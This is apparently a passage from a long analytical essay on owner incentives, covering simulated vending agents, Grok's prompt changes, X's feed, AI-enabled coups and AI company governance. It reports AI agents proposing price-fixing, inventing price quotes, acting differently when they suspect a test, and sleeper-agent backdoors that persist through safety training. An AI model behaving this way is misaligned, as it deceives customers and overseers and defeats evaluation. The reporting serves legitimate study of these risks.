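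Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 decided which misconduct to avoid according to how easily someone could detect it, since fraud is easier to spot than a quiet understanding about prices. Opus 4.8's behavior might also depend on the consequences it expects. When it declined to collude, its written reasoning mentioned possible penalties, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics and integrity. If the written reasons are accurate, Opus 4.8 might collude more where it expected no penalty. But the pricing experiments gave reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals what determines its choices.

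### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also behave badly because it has worked out that no real person will be harmed. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that explains its conduct, the simulation exaggerates how badly it would treat real customers. But in a single run, the same model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it, so its awareness of the simulation did not determine whether it behaved well or badly.

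Recognising a test can also improve a model's conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered a dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the task did not involve running a business.

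cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own investigators examined what happens inside its models during safety tests. They judged that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. cheema's complaint is that the company says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, which a reader would need to know to interpret the other results.

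In Vending-Bench, Fable 5.2 recalled the paper that describes the simulation, including that each product has a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. This suspicion was partly correct, because Andon Labs does build dishonest suppliers and unexpected refund requests into the simulation.

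It did not help the model earn more. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods and finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes the poor result only partly to caution. An owner could not tell from such a score whether the agent would be bolder, or less honest, in a business it believed to be real.

### Real shops

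Real shops avoid this problem, but the agents that have run them have mostly struggled to make money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In milder terms than the simulation's, they instructed it to generate profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic describes the result as close to success, with some curious failures.

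A later trial at the *Wall Street Journal* went worse. Futurism reports that one Claude agent ran a large kiosk in the newsroom while another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, and its decisions to buy a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish ruined it. Like the wasteful managers of agency theory, the agents served the owner's clear profit goal poorly, though they got no personal benefit from what they bought.

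These shops do not show that the misconduct happens only in simulations. Project Vend used an older model than any in the table above, and early models also did badly in the simulation. A model that cannot stock a shop profitably is unlikely to attempt anything as complex as a cartel, and an office kiosk has no competitor to collude with. The clearest comparison would have a recent model such as Opus 5.5 run a real machine, with the simulation's instructions and real suppliers.

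Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines, which had run on six different language models and sold goods worth more than $14,000 to over 500 people. The company monitored the agents for deception and for attempts to scam customers. Sales averaged about $2,000 per machine, so the agents had little to gain from a false quote. The owner of a larger business of this kind could check for false quotes by comparing the prices in the agent's emails with those on its invoices. Some owners may prefer not to check, since Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated more when they could give a machine a profit goal instead of telling it exactly what to report.

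## Grok and X: what an owner can change directly

A company that runs a public chatbot can keep adjusting it while people use it, whereas Andon Labs gave its agents one instruction and left them alone for a simulated year. Few owners have pushed for such changes as openly as Elon Musk. He controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok replies to users' posts. Musk also makes his political opinions public, so outsiders can compare what he wants with what Grok and X do.

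An owner can change such systems at five main points.

| What the owner can change | What it does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the text from which a model first learns | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on answers the company prefers | Only the resulting answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Grok's prompts, which xAI began publishing in May 2025 |
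| Search sources | Supply pages and posts that the model reads before it answers | The searches and links that Grok displays |
| Ranking rules | Order the posts in a feed | The feed, and code that the company published in 2023 and 2026 |

The prompt is the quickest and easiest of these to change, but a published prompt may not explain a model's answers. In February 2025, xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for a prompt instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI removed the instruction, but in tests that April Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control. Grok's search results might also have changed, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was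 right. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

### The South Africa answers

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, even when they had asked about unrelated things such as a baseball player or a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the answers first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern independently.

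Two days later xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. According to the company's statement, reproduced by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated internal policy. xAI restored the old prompt, began publishing its prompts, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not explain what had happened to the staff involved.

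The statement shows that somebody at xAI meant Grok to take a position on South Africa, but Musk's intent is unknown. He had repeatedly promoted the same claim, which makes him an obvious suspect. An employee who shared his view or hoped to please him could also have made the change without being asked. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but chatbots often give false explanations of their own behaviour. The change also doesn't look carefully planned, because Grok brought up the subject in reply to unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog.

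On 15 May, the day before xAI issued its statement, Grok also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly asked for scepticism about "mainstream narratives" in general. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

### The July prompts

Musk's part in the next episode is much better documented. In June a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America was deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Grok then told one user that electing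 more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025).

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how The New York Times tested the effect of such changes. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under various system prompts that xAI had previously used. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents under the July prompt.

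By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times article that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

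The Times's experiment comes close to the counterfactual test, because the reporters changed the owner's instructions and observed the answers. It shows that xAI's instructions shifted the politics of Grok's answers, and Musk's complaints make it reasonable to infer that the company was carrying out his wishes. His influence was more explicit in one exchange, which began when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that Musk called an answer "idiotic" and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matched Musk's view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The answers that moved left suggest that even an owner as determined as Musk has limited control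 through a prompt.

On 8 July, Grok went much further than Musk had publicly asked. It praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update containing outdated, or "deprecated", code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then tested which parts of the instructions had caused the problem and blamed three of them. Grok was to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI's published findings, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, these instructions led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a conversation.

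Musk wanted a chatbot that did less to avoid giving offence, and this probably made antisemitic posts more likely, though nothing suggests that he wanted such posts. xAI withdrew the prompt but did not give up that aim, and on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The instruction to be engaging points to a second, more commercial aim, like the one behind social media feeds.

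### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week. When users asked for its opinion on a disputed question, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with a one-word limit. Its displayed reasoning noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard put a question about the same conflict to Grok 4, and 54 of the 64 citations it gave him concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

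Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which Grok readily repeats, or in its instructions for using search. The behaviour also varied. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

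xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. No evidence shows that Musk wanted the model to consult him, and the behaviour was probably unintended. Even so, Grok's answer may have depended on his opinion, and might have been different if he had posted the opposite. An owner can therefore influence a model without giving it an instruction, because it has learned who the owner is.

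A later episode is harder to interpret. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reports that Grok told users Musk was smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated the chatbot with adversarial prompts. He might have said the same if he had asked for flattery, so his intent is unknown.

In January 2026, attention turned from Grok's opinions to its safeguards because users had been getting it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and X then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Weak safeguards were consistent with Musk's promotion of Grok as less restrained than its rivals, but that does not show that he intended this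 use.

### Did Musk make X's feed favour him?

People could read Grok's prompts and infer what xAI wanted. An owner's intent is harder to infer from a feed, and Twitter's feed already favoured the right before Musk bought the company in 2022. Twitter's own researchers had kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) found that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

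The most direct evidence of Musk's intent dates from February 2023, when one of his posts during the Super Bowl did worse than one by President Joe Biden. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that he ordered major changes to the algorithm. At 2:36 the morning after the game, Musk's cousin sent engineers an urgent request for help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". Musk called the report "bogus" and said he was going after a "disgruntled employee" he claimed was its source, according to Fortune (2023). But he also posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter", which Graham and Andrejevic (2024) take as apparent confirmation of the report.

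Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting users' feeds that month, and found that the algorithm amplified Musk's account far more than any other. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 out of 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. For the US president's posts, the number of people fell from 74 in the chronological feeds to 68 in the algorithmic ones.

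These figures fit Platformer's report but do not prove it. Participants followed Musk more than any other account, so an algorithm that rewards engagement might have promoted him anyway. The researchers also began collecting feeds only a day before the Super Bowl, so they had very little data from before the alleged change for comparison.

Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm than left-leaning ones. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and how agitating an account's posts were. This is evidence against a rule that favours right-leaning accounts as such. It does not rule out the owner's influence, because a boost to Musk's account might also help the people he replied to or retweeted.

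### What the feed did to users' opinions

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether X's feed changes users' political views (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The effects appeared only among the other 1,200 or so, who had started on the chronological feed.

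| Users who started on the chronological feed | Assigned to stay on it | Assigned to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinions made a small but statistically clear shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

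Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people who see the algorithmic feed start to follow conservative activists, and keep seeing their posts after switching back to the chronological feed (last row of the table). An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from turning the algorithm off, but it may have missed changes that had already happened. However, the people who had chosen X's chronological feed might also differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

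The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and of liberal posts by 1.0, and cut posts from news organisations by more than half. It also favoured popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists' posts get more responses, an algorithm that promotes whatever gets a response could favour them without anyone intending it. To learn about Musk's intent, Gauthier and colleagues would have had to compare X's algorithm with the one a different owner would have run, rather than with the chronological feed.

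Musk publicly endorsed Trump a year later, on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic examined engagement on X from January to October of that year and found a sudden change around the time of the endorsement. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent and retweets by 238 per cent, compared with 57 and 152 per cent for other prominent political accounts. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that in a second comparison, between five Republican and five Democratic accounts, the Republican accounts gained more views but not significantly more retweets.

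Someone at X might have changed the algorithm that week, but public interest in Musk would have risen on any network, because he joined Trump's campaign in the same week that a gunman tried to kill Trump. Comparing Musk's account with others can control for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in him. Retweets also grew faster than views for everyone, which suggests that readers had become more engaged and not only that X was showing them more posts. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher whom Iyer quotes, thinks it is hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

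Automated accounts can remove some of this uncertainty, because they have no interest in Musk. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 of them before the election. About half of a user's timeline consists of recommendations from accounts the user does not follow, and right-leaning accounts benefited most from these. This result isolates the algorithm's output better but still doesn't explain it. In January 2026 X published new code, in which a model derived from Grok replaces most of the hand-written rules. A preference that entered such a model through training would be harder to find than a line of code that names an account.

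### Do other companies' models share their makers' views?

Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked models from several countries to describe many prominent political figures, then analysed how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Western models also differed from one another, for example on inclusion and social inequality.

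The paper's title claims more than its method can show. A Chinese company's model may differ from an American one because of its owner's opinions, the text it learned from, or Chinese law, which requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Buyl and colleagues found that the same model gave different assessments in Chinese and in English. The owner is the same in both languages, which means much of the difference must have another cause.

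Grok is evidence that a model need not share its owner's politics. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions. They considered most of the models left-leaning, and xAI's the most left-leaning after OpenAI's. Musk certainly did not want that slant. Without his interventions, Grok's politics would probably have stayed closer to those of its rivals, as the version for businesses suggests.

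Models do seem to favour their makers in a narrower sense. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) report in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that four widely used chatbots associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with competitors'. The preference vanished when the researchers used versions of the models that could not clearly identify their maker. When they told one model that it was another, it favoured the other model's company. This supports Willison's guess about Grok 4. A company may get favourable treatment without asking for it, by telling its model who made it.

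### Concealed loyalty and the power to refuse

xAI's changes to Grok came to light because millions of people could see its answers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what a leader could do with machines whose loyalty did not show. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to take buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn others. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed.

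If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to make such systems loyal to one person. A head of state could openly demand systems that obey him personally, or the head of an AI company could secretly train such loyalty into systems that pass every security test and that the army then buys and deploys. Either way, people would lose the chance to refuse orders. Köbis and colleagues measured a low-stakes form of such refusal in die-roll experiments, where human agents disobeyed instructions to cheat far more often than machines did.

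Concealment of this kind is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Detection is also possible but depends on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams examine a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

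Musk could not get consistent political answers from Grok, let alone dependable service in a conspiracy, and outsiders noticed most of xAI's changes within days. This is weak evidence that owners lack control, because those changes were hasty edits to a prompt. A conspirator could take longer and fine-tune a model to behave normally until the right moment, as the sleeper agents did. He would still need engineers to do the training and keep quiet about it, but the people able to refuse would be a few dozen staff instead of thousands of soldiers, and an owner can choose and dismiss staff.

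Another objection is that human refusal sometimes does harm. Soldiers have disobeyed elected governments, and most coups so far have depended on troops who followed their officers instead of the law. Machines that refused every unlawful order would make such coups harder. Davidson and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend setting rules against using AI to seize power, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

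Soldiers decide separately, so a plot may fail because one unit refuses to act. Copies of one model share the same training and would probably all refuse or all obey, a difference that training alone cannot remove. The last recommendation addresses this by using several suppliers, so that a conspirator would have to corrupt more than one company.

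## AI companies: can boards, charters and laws restrain the owners' incentives?

Few people at xAI can overrule Musk's plans for Grok. Its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have structures meant to let people with no financial stake overrule those who have one. Whether these structures work depends on who appoints and dismisses the directors, and on what the directors stand to lose by saying no.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

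OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited how much investors could earn.

In early November 2023 the nonprofit's board consisted of three outsiders and three of OpenAI's founders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from that month, explains that the board answered only to itself and that a majority of directors could add or remove members. Investors therefore had no vote they could use to push for quick profits.

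On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. Only one of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. Many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of shares, so they had a financial reason to want him back. They may also have been loyal to him, and the board's brief public explanation gave them little reason to support its decision.

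The episode is an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit can restrain a profit motive, because the directors questioned Altman's honesty rather than objecting to a particular product or deal. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, later gave their concern some support by saying that he would tell different people opposite things, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

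### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The directors of such a company must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) notes that this type of company does not limit how much an investor can make, so the cap on investors' returns disappeared. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that, at the time of the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent.

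OpenAI first proposed that its nonprofit give up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with the company for nearly a year, and the final terms kept the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it alone decides whether to give up the special shares that carry this right. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, points out that others can too.

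Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

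| | OpenAI until 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic, as announced in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members | The Foundation's board, for itself and for OpenAI Group | The trust, for a part that grows to a majority; shareholders, for the rest |
| Who can overrule the appointing body | Nobody within the company | Nobody within the company, unless the Foundation gives up its special shares | A large majority of shareholders |
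| What investors hold | A claim on profits up to a cap | Shares with no cap | Shares with no cap |

OpenAI's Foundation has stronger formal protection from investors than Anthropic's trust does. That protection may matter less than it seems, because neither the staff nor Microsoft needed a vote to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. No public clash has yet tested Anthropic's trustees in the same way.

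The Foundation's control also depends on its directors acting differently from OpenAI Group's, but when the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that one of the seven leave OpenAI Group's board within a year. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The board did try to impose its judgement on the chief executive in 2023, but its failure may make later directors less willing to try.

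### A safety committee and a $130 billion stake

The strongest restraint in the California agreement is the power of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Earlier in the negotiations, Not For Private Gain had complained that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission ahead of investors. The final terms resolve that complaint for safety decisions, but the directors may weigh the mission against returns when deciding on pricing, advertising or a sale of the company's technology.

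The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Halting a release could cost the Foundation a lot of money. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. By May 2026 that valuation had reached $852 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). If a halted release reduced the valuation by 5 per cent and the Foundation still owned 26 per cent, it would lose about $11 billion that it could have spent on charity. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It would receive none for a ninefold rise, so the arrangement favours very fast growth over steady growth.

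This link creates a conflict of interest of the kind that Enriques and Zetzsche describe, even though the directors would not keep the money themselves. OpenAI presents the link as an advantage, since the Foundation will have more to give away if the business does well. A director might sincerely believe that one more model would pay for a great deal of medical research. But a release that ended in disaster would damage the Foundation's stake too, so its financial interest does not always favour releasing a model.

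The legal duty to ignore money in safety decisions is hard to enforce from outside. If the committee approves a risky model, its members can say they judged the risk acceptable, and only they know whether the share price affected that judgement. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on where their duties lie. OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide the training.

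### A competitor sues over the charity

Musk helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for turning a charity into a business that enriched its leaders. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and award damages that news reports put at $79 billion to $150 billion.

In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the time limit was three years for a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk announced an appeal. It was still undecided whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money for the company.

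The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, but it shows how hard it is to enforce such a purpose in court when a company changes gradually. Musk testified that he could not have sued over a theft he only suspected might happen, while OpenAI argued that he had known enough to sue years earlier. OpenAI also produced evidence that in 2018 he had agreed it would probably need a for-profit arm to attract large investors.

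Musk understood the business and had a reason to complain. He also owned a competitor that would have gained if the court had broken up OpenAI's leadership, which OpenAI's lawyers emphasized. A self-interested plaintiff can still bring a sound case, but the jury never ruled on the substance of his claims. The attorneys general remained the public's main protection, and the judge had seemed very reluctant to disturb their settlement.

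### Rules about whom a model should obey

Boards restrain the people who run a company. Both companies have also tried to restrain their models, by publishing documents that rank whose instructions a model should follow and training the models to comply.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the document it calls Claude's constitution. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products with Claude, then users. But Claude should not obey Anthropic blindly, and it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Claude may weigh the harm its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but it should not favour the company when giving information or advice.

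OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar ranking, which it calls a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. The model should not pursue aims beyond these instructions, such as protecting itself from being switched off.

Davidson and colleagues fear that replacing soldiers and officials with machines would remove people who can refuse orders. If training worked perfectly, the constitution's clause on illegitimate power would restore some of that check, because the machine could refuse its owner. But the owner also writes the clause and can delete it. Publishing the constitution makes a deletion easier to notice, as it did with Grok's prompts, but doesn't show whether a model follows the rules that remain. For instance, the constitution puts great weight on honesty, yet Claude Opus 5.5 invented price quotes in Andon Labs' simulated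 vending business.

Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The most serious dispute so far over a maker's limits concerned a model for a specialised customer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The contract allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

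The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An agency might, for example, lawfully collect scattered records about millions of people, too many for any staff to read, and then have a model read them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

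The department thought a supplier should not decide such things. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority and operational control "belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and "not a tech company". This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors, and a company that may veto lawful operations for good reasons could later do so for bad ones. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but held that Anthropic could decline to sell its product for two purposes. That leaves the government free to pursue them by other means.

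On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called his concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

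Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

### Two rulings on one refusal

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares their wording, on which much of the outcome depended.

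| | Federal district court, California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
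| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion from defence work upheld, by two judges to one |

The appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the majority held that the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which the majority considered manipulation of the product's design. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government disliked.

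The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The counterfactual test here is to ask what the department would have done if Anthropic had refused the same two uses but never criticised the government in public. The appeals court noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy, and that Hegseth tied his deadline to a contract clause. That suggests the department would have dropped Anthropic even if it had stayed silent. But if the department had only wanted a more obliging supplier, it could have let the contract go. The district court pointed out that officials instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, yet kept negotiating with it afterwards and told it that they were "very close". It also cited their complaints about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal probably explains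 why the department wanted to stop using Claude, while anger at Anthropic's criticism, or a wish to warn other suppliers, better explains the severity of the penalty.

Anthropic remains excluded from defence contracts but can work with other agencies, and contractors may use Claude for non-defence work. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

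### What the refusal cost and whom it restrained

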